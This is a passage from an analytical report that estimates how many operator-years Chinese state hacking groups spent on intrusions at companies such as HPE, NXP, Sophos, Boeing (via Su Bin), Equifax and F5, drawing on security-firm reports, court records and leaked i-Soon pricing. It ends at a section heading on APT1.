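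The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, which competes with China's Huawei to build 5G networks, is a better example of a company that the hackers targeted in its own right. Suspected Chinese spies hacked it five times between 2014 and 2017. After fighting off a wave of attacks in 2015, Ericsson found in September 2016 that the intruders had returned, this time through its connection to HPE. They altered logs, deleted files and searched for documents containing particular strings of characters.

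The hackers returned by another route after a defeat, which is good evidence of persistence. But the HPE connection was already available, so they could reuse work they had done for the whole campaign. Their choice of material also suggests that not all of the work was careful. Sometimes they seemed to want project schedules, and another time they took product manuals, some of which were already public.

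### NXP

NXP makes chips for cars, payment systems and contactless cards. The hacking group Chimera was in its network from October 2017 until early 2020, according to Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. Unlike HPE, NXP appears to have been targeted for its own technology. The hackers looked for chip designs and read employees' emails.

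The hackers seem to have got into NXP's network with little effort. They used employees' passwords from earlier leaks at sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and found a way around the second login step. After that they returned every few weeks to collect more material. NXP has confirmed that they took intellectual property but says it suffered no material damage. Van Gerven writes in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that it is unclear which designs or software the hackers got.

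The regularity of these visits allows a rough estimate of the labour. October 2017 to early 2020 is about 120 weeks, so if the hackers came every three weeks, they made about 40 visits. With one operator working for two days each time, the visits took 80 working days, a little over a third of an operator-year. With three operators working for a full working week each time, they took 600 working days, or 2.7 operator-years. The first break-in and the search for the right servers would add to both figures. The length of the visits and the number of operators are guesses, but the total would reach ten operator-years only if the visits were much longer or involved many more people.

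The group's other victims support the same conclusion. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant* reports that they included seven Taiwanese chip companies and the Dutch airline Transavia. Six operators working full time for 28 months would supply 14 operator-years, or about 1.6 per victim if split equally among NXP and these eight. NXP may have received more than an equal share because the hackers stayed so long, but any undiscovered victims would have left less for it.

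CyCraft's *Operation Chimera* (2020), an investigation of break-ins at chip companies in 2018 and 2019, describes the campaign as an attack on the whole industry. The hackers also targeted the companies' subsidiaries and competitors. Their malware combined existing tools, so it probably needed little development for any one victim. They wanted source code, software kits and documents about chip projects, and much of what they learned about finding these at one company would have helped them at the next.

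NXP is therefore a case of sustained interest that took modest effort. NXP didn't know the hackers were there during those two years, so there were no known evictions, and nothing forced the hackers to build new tools or find another way in. If NXP had discovered them in 2018, they would have had to either give up or work harder to stay.

### VerdantBamboo

In September 2025 the security company Volexity discovered BRICKSTORM malware on a file-storage system at an organisation it has not named. Volexity calls the hackers VerdantBamboo and says they overlap with the group Google calls UNC5221, according to The Hacker News (2026). HEAL Security reports that they had been in the network for at least 18 months, so they got in by about March 2024.

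By then the hackers had spread to several systems, stolen passwords and reached the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts. They had also broken into the outside firm that managed its computers. They returned within days after the victim cleaned its network. VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* describes how they used stolen administrator passwords to open a new connection through the victim's firewall. They then installed a second backdoor, PLENET, on another storage device.

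The hackers' return prompted an investigation at the managed-services firm. CyberSensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* reports that Volexity found a version of BRICKSTORM there, on a firewall the hackers had controlled for at least 18 months. They may have used the firm only to reach this victim, or they may also have wanted access to the firm's other clients. If they wanted both, only part of the effort over those 18 months was directed at this victim.

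The quick return means that somebody noticed the loss of access and had the time and means to regain it. Switching to another backdoor also took some preparation. VPNCentral describes PLENET as previously undocumented, but The Hacker News also calls it GRIMBOLT, and the second name suggests that someone else had already found it. The hackers therefore probably had it before this intrusion and didn't write it for this victim. Since they already had the passwords, a single operator could have broken back in within a few days.

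The effort in the 18 months before that is harder to judge, because the dates are consistent with very different amounts of work. One operator who spent a day a month in the network would have worked 18 days, less than a tenth of an operator-year, while two who worked there full time would have put in three operator-years, more than thirty times as much.

Google saw a similar reaction in another BRICKSTORM case. The hackers installed the copy with the built-in delay after the victim had begun to investigate, so they were watching the response and preparing for their eviction. Installing it took attention, though it needed no further work once in place. Yoder and colleagues also found no control domains or malware samples that the hackers had used against more than one victim. Someone had to prepare a separate set for each victim, though software can do much of that.

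In some of the intrusions investigated, these hackers sought the emails of developers and system administrators, and in several they downloaded the company's source code. Google thinks the stolen data could help them find new zero-days and reach the victims' customers. If so, some of the work at each company also went into developing tools for later targets.

They worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. The investigators' report *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) also ties APT10 to China Standard Time. These hours look like those of ordinary office jobs, but they do not show how many people were involved.

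| Victim | Known period | Signs of real work | Reasons to discount the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard and HPE | January 2010 to about 2017 | Repeated returns; thefts timed before evictions; probably several teams | Much of the work was aimed at customers |
| Ericsson | Five break-ins, 2014 to 2017 | Return by a new route after a defeat | Used access that served the whole campaign |
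| NXP | October 2017 to early 2020 | Visits every few weeks | Existing tools; at least eight other victims |
| VerdantBamboo's victim | At least 18 months to September 2025, then a return | Re-entry within days with another backdoor | Passwords already stolen; earlier activity unknown |

On this evidence, HPE drew the most work, although it is doubtful how much of that work was aimed at HPE itself. Ericsson drew the second most, because its defenders repeatedly forced the hackers to start again. NXP was the clearest case of a company targeted for its own technology, but hacking it may have taken only one to three operator-years.

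### Intrusions that nobody found

We can date these cases because somebody found the hackers, often with outside help. NXP learned of its intruders only because Chimera also attacked the airline Transavia. The security company Fox-IT was investigating that attack when it noticed connections between the hackers and NXP's network. An outside body such as the police or a security company alerted the victim in 34 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025.

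Dwell times from known cases can be a poor guide to how long careful hackers stay. Suppose 100 groups of hackers each break into a different company. Fifty of the groups are careless, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being caught in any month. The other 50 are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance. After a year, the companies will have caught about 47 of the careless groups and 6 of the careful ones. Careless groups will make up nearly nine in ten of the known cases, but almost all the groups still inside will be careful.

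Some hackers also leave before anyone looks for them. In several BRICKSTORM cases they had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups of the machines. A victim without such backups might have concluded that nothing had happened. NVISO (2025), a European security company, found that hackers had been using BRICKSTORM against European industries since at least 2022. Any company that kept no backups and that the hackers entered and left in those early years is missing from Google's average of 393 days.

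Published durations are mostly too short, because evidence of when an intrusion began is often lost and the longest intrusions may still be going on. Published figures for effort could be biased either way. Hackers who are busy in a network leave more traces than those who let a backdoor sit idle, so investigators should find the labour-intensive cases more often. But an intelligence service that badly wants one company's secrets can devote much of its labour to staying hidden, and the more it does so, the less likely anyone is to count that labour.

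## Campaigns against security and software suppliers

Victims usually see only the part of a hacking effort that happens in their own network. Sophos, the security company that reported Crimson Palace, also saw some of the preparation, because it secretly watched people in China develop attacks on its firewalls. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so whoever controls it has a way in. Sophos calls the whole series of attacks Pacific Rim. Its *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) covers December 2018 to March 2024 and is one of the most detailed public accounts of several Chinese groups targeting one company's products.

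### The breach at Cyberoam

In December 2018, a small computer that ran a wall display began scanning the network at the Indian headquarters of Cyberoam, a firewall maker that Sophos had bought in 2014. Most of the programs on the computer were common, so the hackers looked unskilled at first. Sophos then found the rest of the intrusion through a login key on the machine. The hackers had found a new way to move from the office network into the company's cloud accounts, and they had installed a large, complex rootkit (a program that hides an intruder's presence) that Sophos had never seen.

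The only evidence of how many people took part is the recollection of Craig Jones, then a senior security manager at Sophos. He told Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, that two or three people were working together at different consoles. One had apparently copied a login key and passed its password to a colleague, who kept mistyping it. This figure is a minimum because it includes only the people at the keyboard during the sessions Jones's team could see.

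The hackers gained access to Cyberoam's stored source code. Jones's team assumed they had copied it but had too little monitoring to be sure. Sophos was building its new firewall partly from Cyberoam's code, and Andrew Brandt, another former employee, says the hackers later used the stolen code to look for flaws. If he is right, the breach was preparation for the attacks that followed. Sophos itself has only speculated that the hackers wanted information for developing malware (Paganini, 2024, *Sophos details five years of China-linked threat actors’ activity targeting network devices*).

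### Waves of attacks from 2020

In April 2020, hackers used a zero-day vulnerability to infect about 81,000 Sophos firewalls worldwide and steal passwords and settings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware*. Sophos fixed its customers' devices in about two days. The hackers then changed their malware to encrypt a victim's files if the victim tried to remove the malware, but the encryption didn't work.

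Dutch police seized the server that controlled the attack, which Sophos named Asnarök. Jones told Rhysider that the server was a basic machine onto which somebody had copied a few scripts by hand, not the automated system he had expected. One person could have set it up, so the huge number of victims is not evidence of a large team.

On 17 June, 56 days after the first attack began, the hackers started using a second zero-day. This time they left a small program on each firewall that waited for commands, and had no central server for the police to seize. Sophos later found a version of the same program, dated 9 April, on a device that probably belonged to the attackers. That was nearly two weeks before the first attack, so the hackers were already preparing a second attack before they knew they would need one, although Brandt remembers it as a workaround they developed within six to eight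 weeks of the fix. They may have had two teams, or one team that had finished the first attack and moved on.

About 175 internet addresses sent commands to the infected firewalls that month. They can't be used to count the people involved either, because all of them belonged to a network that conceals where traffic comes from.

In July 2020 Sophos began installing hidden monitoring software on firewalls that it was highly confident belonged to the attackers. These devices stood out, Jones says, because their users switched between old and new versions of the firewall's software five or six times a day, whereas an ordinary customer might update once a month. The monitoring soon exposed a third zero-day, which hackers had already used against a law firm and an IT services company. Sophos released a fix three days later and hid it among several unrelated ones, because it knew the hackers were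 reading its support articles.

Sophos describes seven new ways into its firewalls that hackers used over the whole period:

| First seen in attacks | Way in | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | New flaw (Asnarök) | About 81,000 firewalls worldwide |
| June 2020 | New flaw, already under test in April | Any device with its web portal open to the internet |
| July 2020 | New flaw, found through Sophos's monitoring | A law firm and an IT services company |
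| November 2020 | New flaw in the older Cyberoam firewalls | Devices that hackers then used as relays for other attacks |
| March 2022 | New flaw, also reported to Sophos for a reward | A few chosen victims, including a government department and a Tibetan organisation |
| September 2022 | New flaw | Financial, military and state security bodies, mainly in Asia |
| November 2023 | A way around the fix for the previous flaw | A few victims, mostly government bodies outside South and Southeast Asia |

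### A turn to chosen victims

Starting in 2021, the hackers shifted from infecting every firewall they could find to attacking selected organisations by hand. Sophos's timeline dates the change only to 2021, SecurityWeek's *Sophos Used Custom Implants to Surveil Chinese Hackers Targeting Firewall Zero-Days* to late 2021, and Paganini to mid-2022. The dates may differ because the change was gradual. Hackers were already choosing some victims in the summer of 2020, and in June 2023 they were again attacking old, unpatched firewalls indiscriminately.

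The later victims included a nuclear regulator, a military command facility and the airport of a national capital, all in the same country. The hackers used similar tools at each. Elsewhere, they targeted a military hospital, power and water companies, and an embassy that was about to receive senior members of China's Politburo.

Some of the hackers' work targeted very few victims. In February 2022 Sophos recorded a hacker it calls TStark testing a rootkit whose name and files imitated Sophos's own. It found the rootkit on only three victims' devices, at a high-level government office, that office's technology partner and a military hospital. In May 2023 Sophos found a backdoor at a government intelligence agency that could survive a firewall software update. A device in Shanghai that probably belonged to the hackers had the same backdoor and ran exactly the same outdated software as the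 agency's firewall, apparently because someone had built a copy of that firewall to practise on.

Other tools took the hackers much less work. Even against a high-value target, hackers do not always use elaborate tools if simple ones work. One rootkit came from a public website, with its optional features removed, and another was based on code that an older Chinese group, Winnti, had used. At the nuclear regulator, the hackers combined a simple backdoor with free software.

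The most ambitious project was a bootkit, which loads before a device's operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. Sophos caught an early version on a test device in August 2022 and has never seen it in an attack. Brandt says the hackers only managed to ruin the firewall they tried it on. The work still counts toward the hackers' effort, although no victim would have known about it.

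### Chengdu, Sichuan Silence and the American charges

Sophos traced much of the preparation to Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province. The earliest experiments it found for the first attack were on a firewall there that had been active since February 2020 and whose user went by the name gbigmao. Sophos concluded with medium confidence that the device belonged to a research institute of Sichuan Silence, a private security company in the city. A former researcher at a Chengdu university previously had one of TStark's devices.

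Two reports to Sophos's bug bounty programme also raised suspicion. The day before Asnarök came to light, somebody in Chengdu reported a different serious flaw in the same product. Sophos has low confidence that this report was connected to Asnarök. In March 2022 it paid $20,000 for a report of a flaw that turned out to be already in use by hackers. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but their device was in China. If the researcher knew the hackers, the report is hard to reconcile with tight central control, because it exposed a flaw that state hackers were using against a government department.

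Sophos' *Pacific Rim* describes "an assembly line of zero-day exploit development" associated with educational institutions in Sichuan. According to Paganini, Sophos is highly confident that the developers' work then went to several distinct state groups with different aims and tools. This fits the evidence from victims. Sophos is highly confident that the people who got around its fix in November 2023 were a different group from those who had used the original flaw, because their tools, servers and victims all differed.

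It is less clear which groups were responsible. Sophos (2024) lists overlaps with APT31, APT41 and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into critical infrastructure. The APT31 link has independent support, because France's cybersecurity agency blamed that group for the November 2020 attacks. The evidence for Volt Typhoon looks weaker. At the nuclear regulator, the only link Sophos found was a free tool that Volt Typhoon also uses.

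On 10 December 2024 the United States charged gbigmao, whose real name is Guan Tianfeng, with conspiring to develop and use the malware behind Asnarök. The Treasury sanctioned him and his employer, Sichuan Silence, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. More than 23,000 of the infected firewalls were in the United States, and 36 of those protected critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *US sanctions Chinese cyber firm for compromising ‘thousands’ of firewalls in 2020*. The charges cover the 2020 attack but not the four years after it, and Guan has not stood trial.

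Axios' *U.S. sanctions, charges Chinese hacker for infecting firewalls* (2024) describes Sichuan Silence as a contractor whose main clients are intelligence agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice names one customer, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police and is separate from the MSS. The Record, citing the Natto blog, reports that the company has nearly 300 employees. But the company also sold email monitoring, password cracking and tools for suppressing public opinion, so most of them may have had nothing to do with firewalls.

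### Estimating the effort behind Pacific Rim

Sophos recorded six new flaws, a way around one fix, at least two rootkits that it had not seen elsewhere, and an unfinished bootkit. It also saw the hackers respond to its defences by changing the first attack twice while it was under way, trying to stop firewalls from receiving fixes and, by February 2021, interfering with the data that infected devices sent it. Sophos says the hackers "brought in more experienced operators", but it does not explain how it knows. The same people could also have improved their methods over two years of practice.

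The timeline does not give staff numbers, the hours the hackers worked, the total number of victims in the later campaigns, or which group was behind most of the attacks. Sophos warns that the timeline is not a complete account.

Jones gave the closest thing to a count of the attackers when he told Rhysider that Sophos was watching "about seven different actors", who worked office hours in China. Some were doing the same work in different places. He inferred that they worked for separate contractors, because competing firms would duplicate research but a single government department would not. This is plausible but not conclusive, since two government agencies could also duplicate each other's work. His memory also differs from the written record in places. For example, he recalls that the June 2020 attack was aimed at particular parts of Asia, but the timeline describes it as indiscriminate.

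It is also unclear whether Jones meant seven people or seven teams. Sophos dates the main run of attacks from early 2020 through much of 2022. Seven people working full time for three years would have put in:

7 × 3 = 21 person-years

If each of the 21 "actors" was a team of five, the total would be 105 people. But Sophos's monitoring also picked up other manufacturers' devices on the same networks as the hackers' test firewalls, so the hackers may have been working on those products too. If they spent only a third of their time on Sophos, their effort would equal 7 people working full-time if each actor was one person, or 35 if each was a team of five.

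The output gives a rough check. If each of the seven ways in took three people four months, or one person-year, and the custom malware took another seven person-years, the total is 14 person-years, near the bottom of the range. This leaves out failed research, which may have taken longer than everything that worked.

Most of this labour was development. The operators who then entered customers' networks would add to the total. Sophos saw signs that they worked by hand, such as file names and cleaned-up logs that varied from one victim to the next, but it could not tell how many operators there were.

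Sophos's defences also affected how much effort the hackers put in. Brandt says the company sometimes sent a fix to every firewall except the hackers' own, so an attack would work in their laboratory and fail everywhere else. This wasted the hackers' work, and they had to put more effort into finding out how Sophos was watching them. Hackers would have used less effort of this kind on a company that noticed less, although that company would have lost more.

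Sophos chose what to publish about these attacks and, because it sells security products, had an interest in presenting its opponents as formidable and its response as successful. Parts of its account have outside support, since British officials analysed the rootkit that imitated Sophos's files, Volexity worked on the Tibetan case, and Dutch police examined the server. Its claims about the attackers' effort have less outside support. Paganini quotes Sophos's judgement that the attacks showed a commitment it had "rarely seen" in nearly 40 years, but nobody outside the company can check that comparison.

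The record also doesn't show that Sophos drew more effort than its competitors. Sophos may have the longest public record of attacks mainly because it looked the hardest for them. The same report lists Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper, Check Point and others among the manufacturers that the hackers targeted, and Jones thinks many of them don't collect enough data to notice.

### SentinelOne, F5 and Microsoft

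SentinelOne also sells security products and chose to publish its case. It has high confidence that the hackers who probed its servers in October 2024 only mapped some of them and checked which were available, probably to prepare for later action. They may have been interested for some time. SentinelOne found that an internet domain imitating its name was registered in October 2023, at the same second as one later used in an attack on a South Asian government body. This suggests forethought but very little labour, since domains can be registered in bulk.

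The break-in at the firm that handled SentinelOne's hardware is even harder to count as effort aimed at SentinelOne. It was part of an operation with more than 70 victims in manufacturing, government, finance and other fields between July 2024 and March 2025. SentinelOne does not know whether the hackers were trying to reach it through the firm.

SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* also describes North Koreans who applied for jobs at the company and ransomware groups looking for ways to misuse its software. In *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, Uren (2025) could not remember another security company describing the range of its attackers in such detail. Because so few companies publish such accounts, nobody can say whether SentinelOne's experience is typical.

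On 15 October 2025, the American company F5 announced in a securities filing that state hackers had maintained long-term access to its systems. F5's BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. According to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025), F5 had detected the hackers on 9 August. The hackers took parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. *F5 Security Incident*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that investigators have attributed the intrusion to a Chinese espionage group and found no sign that the group tampered with F5's software.

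"Long-term" could mean one year or several, so an outsider can't convert it into operator-years. The files the hackers took help explain why they stayed. Notes on undisclosed flaws contain research that F5's engineers have already done, so a team that steals them may save months of the kind of work that Sophos watched in Chengdu. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* reports more than 600,000 internet-facing hosts behind BIG-IP products, so even one usable flaw could justify a long intrusion into F5.

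In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, investigated the intrusion and reported in 2024 that it could not establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The public record therefore does not show when they began work on obtaining it, the most important part of the operation.

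The Board traced Storm-0558's history with the help of industry researchers, who link the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than twenty other companies, and to the theft of SecurID information from RSA in 2011. If the link is right, at least one of the two groups inside RSA was Chinese. RSA's login keys and Microsoft's signing key both prove to a computer that a user is who they claim to be. The group seems to have specialised in systems that control access to other systems.

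The group gained fourteen years of experience between Aurora and the 2023 intrusion, but it did not spend all of that time on Microsoft. Ten people working throughout that period would supply 140 operator-years, spread across all of the group's targets. What they learned at RSA may have shortened the work at Microsoft. Long experience can therefore reduce the labour a new intrusion takes while making the hackers more dangerous to the company.

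### Counting effort against a supplier

An intelligence service can justify far more work on a supplier than on an ordinary company, because breaching one supplier can give it access to many networks. Russian hackers, for example, reached government agencies through updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Hackers who get into a security company may also learn how thousands of other organisations protect themselves, according to SentinelOne, quoted in Cyber Daily.

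Work on a single flaw can give attackers a way into many devices. If one developer spent six months on the flaw behind Asnarök, that would average about 40 seconds of work for each of 81,000 firewalls, although the full six months went into defeating Sophos's product.

The total for Sophos therefore depends on which labour is counted. The only known work inside the company's own network is the Cyberoam breach, which would have taken 0.75 operator-years if three operators worked on it full time for three months. Adding the research on Sophos's firewalls brings the total to between about 8 and 106 person-years, using the estimates above. Including the attacks on customers would raise it further, but most of that labour was aimed at ministries, hospitals and exile groups, which the attackers reached through Sophos's firewalls.

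The middle figure is the most useful one for a defender at Sophos, since the company has to protect its products as well as its offices. It is less suitable for estimating how much effort a valuable company can draw, because the people in Chengdu studied firewalls that organisations all over the world had installed. A company whose products give no access to other networks would draw the same effort only if its secrets alone were worth it to the attackers.

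## Staff and costs in court records and leaked files

Sophos could watch its attackers, but it had to guess how many there were and never learned what their work cost. For some other Chinese operations, American prosecutors have named the officers, hackers and insiders involved. In one case, the FBI obtained emails in which the hackers described their preparation, costs and results. A 2024 leak from the contractor i-Soon and the US charges that followed add information about prices.

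### Su Bin and the C-17

Su Bin was a Chinese businessman whose small company, Lode-Tech, dealt mainly in aircraft cable harnesses. In 2016 he admitted conspiring with two people in China to break into American companies' networks, including Boeing's, between October 2008 and March 2014, according to Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016). The best-documented theft was of data on the C-17, Boeing's large military transport. Su's partners were Chinese military officers, whom prosecutors call UC1 and UC2 in the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

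UC1 broke into the networks, and Su supplied the knowledge of aircraft. Su told the officers whom to target and which files to take, then translated the files and explained why they mattered. According to the court record, UC1 asked him on 21 January 2010 which C-17 files were important. On 26 January, Su sent back a 1,467-page list of files with 146 files and folders highlighted, so choosing what to steal took one person at most five days.

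UC1 reported that the hackers first got into Boeing's internal network in January 2010 after "a few months' hard work and untiring efforts", according to eWeek's *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network*. They found 18 domains and about 10,000 machines. They wrote that the C-17 files were on a "secret network" that was normally cut off from the rest and opened only when project staff had entered a code. In August 2012, one officer told the other that the C-17 theft had taken a year and cost 2.7 million yuan (about €328,000), TechCentral.ie reports.

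If Su and the two officers had all worked on the C-17 full time for that year, they would have put in three person-years. If each person cost 300,000 yuan a year, which is a guess, the 2.7 million yuan could have paid for nine person-years if it all went to staff, or four and a half if servers and other expenses took half. A reasonable range for the C-17 theft is therefore three to nine person-years.

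The three men also had many other targets. One attachment to their emails listed 32 American military projects, and they wrote about a missile that India and Russia were developing together, Taiwan's military plans and Tibetan independence groups. Three people working full time from October 2008 to March 2014 would supply about 16 person-years, or half a person-year for each of the 32 projects. Prosecutors arguing for a longer sentence estimated the loss at $1.5 million to $1.9 million and said the hackers' operating costs were similar. The 2.7 million yuan for the C-17 was worth about $430,000 in 2012, roughly a quarter of the prosecutors' figure. However, prosecutors had a reason to prefer high figures, because a loss above $1.5 million meant a heavier recommended sentence.

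### Reasons to doubt the hackers' figures

The hackers' figures for how much they took differ. The Register (2014) reports their claim of 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes, while TechCentral.ie gives 85 gigabytes and the prosecutors' sentencing document cites a claim by UC1 of 85,000 files. Someone may have copied a number wrongly, or the hackers may have counted differently at different times.

The hackers also had reasons to exaggerate. Security Affairs reports that they had received about $1 million to build a team and infrastructure outside China, so they had to show their funders results. Su hoped to get "big money" for the C-17 data and called a Chinese company that paid $5,000 "too stingy". They could ask for more if the job sounded difficult. Their description of a "secret network" also fits poorly with what they took from it. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S.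 military cargo plane* (2014) found no evidence that the data included classified information. According to Security Affairs, the FBI agent who wrote the complaint warned that the hackers could have exaggerated their success and the scope of their operations.

The group did steal C-17 files. Su admitted it, and an Air Force officer calculated what seven of the stolen technical manuals had cost to produce. How much the group took and how much it spent are uncertain. The estimate of three to nine person-years is too high if the hackers inflated their expenses, and too low if the 2.7 million yuan left out the officers' military pay.

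More people may also have been involved than the "just three operatives" that China used according to *The Shadow War* (Sciutto, 2019). The emails describe an intelligence officer outside China who could forward stolen data, and people who collected it in Hong Kong or Macao and carried it to the mainland. Su showed some of the C-17 files to experts in China. UC1 also credited the break-in to "internal coordination", which eWeek takes as a sign that he worked in a group of hackers. The group's reports went to a department of the PLA's General Staff, according to Kidwell in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, so someone there presumably had to read them.

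The case shows how much effort was enough to steal the data, but China may have been willing to put in much more. One of the documents Su translated was the flight test plan for the F-35 fighter. A former Lockheed Martin engineer told the court that the plan had taken 59,959 hours to create, or about 30 years of work for one person. That is nearly twice the 16 person-years that Su and the two officers could have worked during the whole conspiracy. China could have put several times as much work into the operation and still saved labour.

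### The turbofan campaign

From January 2010 to May 2015, officers of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau ran hackers who sought the technology behind an airliner turbofan engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American company. Prosecutors charged two intelligence officers, six hackers and two company insiders, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Indicts Chinese Hacker-Spies in Conspiracy to Steal Aerospace Secrets*. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time.

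Some of the ten may not have worked on the engine. *Justice Department Charges Chinese Intelligence Officers and Recruits in Commercial Hacking Conspiracy* (Kahn, 2018) notes that the indictment covers two conspiracies. HSToday names only five hackers in its description of the engine campaign, so the sixth hacker may have been involved only in the other conspiracy.

Five hackers working full time for the five years and five months would have put in 27 operator-years. The two officers would bring the total to about 38 person-years. The insiders had jobs at the French company, so they could give the MSS only part of their time. Prosecutors don't say how much time anyone spent on the engine.

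The hackers also spent some of their time breaking into firms that made parts for the engine, including companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon. If the 27 operator-years were split equally among these three and the French manufacturer, each would have received just under seven. The French manufacturer may have received more because it was developing the engine and the MSS had recruited people there, but the suppliers may have been the easier way to get some of the designs.

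This is a better example than Boeing of how a state goes after one commercial technology. The MSS pursued the technology for more than five years and attacked several companies that had part of it. It also used human sources, which are one of the support costs in the formula for effort. The insiders, Gu Gen and Tian Xi, helped the hackers get into the French company, which had an office in Suzhou, in the same province as the MSS bureau. An employee's help can save hackers weeks of work, so an operation with good human sources may need few operators even against an important target.

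### The four officers charged over Equifax

The American credit reporting agency Equifax keeps financial and personal records on most US adults. In 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute with hacking it in 2017. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* describes a three-month campaign in which they stole Equifax's trade secrets and the personal information of nearly 150 million Americans.

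Four people working full time for three months put in one operator-year. This is one of the few cases in which prosecutors name the hackers, give a period and describe a single victim, so this estimate relies on fewer guesses than the others. It is still uncertain because the officers may have worked on other targets during those months and colleagues may have helped them.

The four officers ran about 9,000 queries on Equifax's systems, according to JURIST's *US indicts four Chinese military members over Equifax hacking* (2020). That is about 140 per working day, or 35 for each officer, which four people could manage even without automation. Most of the work probably came later, because a list of 150 million people is useful to an intelligence service only after somebody has organised it, matched it with other records and searched it for people worth approaching. The estimate of one operator-year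 excludes this later work because the indictment covers only the theft.

| Case | People in the estimate | Period | Most they could have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin | Su and two officers | October 2008 to March 2014 | About 16 person-years, across dozens of projects |
| Turbofan engine | Two MSS officers and five hackers | January 2010 to May 2015 | About 38 person-years, across at least four companies |
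| Equifax | Four PLA officers | Three months in 2017 | One operator-year, on one company |

### People missing from the charges

Prosecutors can charge only the people they have identified, and they sometimes indicate how many others were involved. One indictment concerns hackers who worked for the MSS's bureau in Hubei province, some of them through a front company called Wuhan XRZ. The US Department of Justice charged seven men and said they belonged to a group along with "dozens of identified MSS intelligence officers, contractor hackers and support personnel". If "dozens" means 36 other people, prosecutors charged about one in six of the people they had identified. The group may also have had members they did not identify.

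The turbofan indictment also refers to unnamed people. In the words of the US Department of Justice, the "supervising and managing officers" of the Jiangsu bureau included the two defendants "and others". If the seven men in the estimate were only one in six of those involved, as in Hubei, the total would be 42 people and up to 228 person-years. There is no evidence that this proportion applied in Jiangsu, and many of the extra people would have worked part-time or on other targets. But the estimate of 38 person-years could be several times too low for the whole operation, even though it assumes that everyone named worked full time.

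Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told Sciutto that the bureau's cyber division knows of perhaps 10 per cent or less of intrusions like Su Bin's. This is one former official's impression, but if it is right, the known cases may not be typical. Su and his partners used ordinary email accounts such as Gmail, which American investigators can search with a court order. Operations whose members communicate more carefully are less likely to end in an indictment, and an intelligence service probably requires more care for the targets it values most.

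Indictments are better evidence of who employs the hackers. Another indictment concerns Hainan Xiandun, a company whose employees hacked or tried to hack dozens of victims in the United States, Europe, Asia and elsewhere under the direction of MSS officers in Hainan province. According to the US Department of Justice, security researchers had been tracking the company's intrusions under 13 names, including APT40, Leviathan and Kryptonite Panda.

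### What i-Soon charged

i-Soon hacked for both the MSS and the police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security. Somebody put its internal documents online in February 2024. American prosecutors charged some of its employees about a year later, in March 2025, as described in SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives*.

i-Soon at times had over 100 employees, and it worked with at least 43 different bureaus of the two ministries, according to the US Department of Justice. If all 43 had been customers at once, a staff of 100 would have come to 2.3 employees per customer, including managers, sales staff and trainers. The company could still have put ten people on one job, but only by leaving much less for the rest. Its known victims ranged from two New York newspapers to the US Commerce Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

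i-Soon charged the ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its revenue gives a rough idea of how much labour that price could cover. Prosecutors say it earned tens of millions of dollars and date the hacking from about 2016 to 2023. If i-Soon took in $30 million over seven years and employed 100 people throughout, each employee would have brought in about $43,000 a year. At that rate, a $10,000 inbox would pay for about three months of one person's work and a $75,000 inbox for about 21 months.

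These figures are probably too high for an average inbox. The revenue also had to cover rent, equipment and failed attempts, and i-Soon sold other services. If i-Soon took in $60 million instead of $30 million, the estimated times would halve. The price may depend on how much the customer wanted the contents rather than how hard the inbox was to open. A hacker who controls a company's mail server can open a second inbox with little extra work, so an order for 20 inboxes at one company would take less than 20 times the labour of one.

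The prices can also leave out some of the work. The US Department of Justice says i-Soon sometimes hacked victims on its own initiative, then tried to sell the data to different bureaus. If nobody bought the data, i-Soon's labour wouldn't show up in any ministry's spending. The company also charged extra for analysing what it had stolen, so the price of an inbox doesn't include that work. A ministry that used its own analysts would have had the same cost without paying i-Soon for the analysis.

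The largest omission may be tools and access that the state already owned. If an MSS bureau gives a contractor a zero-day or a working password, the contractor can charge little for a job that cost the state a great deal. Contractors can also rent such help from one another. The Nanjing company behind QTFY's scanning platform sold other operators access to the platform and to a system called QTRouter, according to The Bureau, which cites an FBI affidavit. QTRouter hid the origin of attacks by sending traffic through hacked devices and rented servers. A customer's accounts would show only the fee, not the years other people had spent building these systems.

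i-Soon's prices are therefore a guide to what a Chinese bureau pays for a small, routine job. They are a poor guide to an operation against a well-defended company. Breaking into a technology company's design servers may take months of reconnaissance and tools that i-Soon did not have, and i-Soon's prices for inboxes do not cover that kind of work.

### The average victim of APT1

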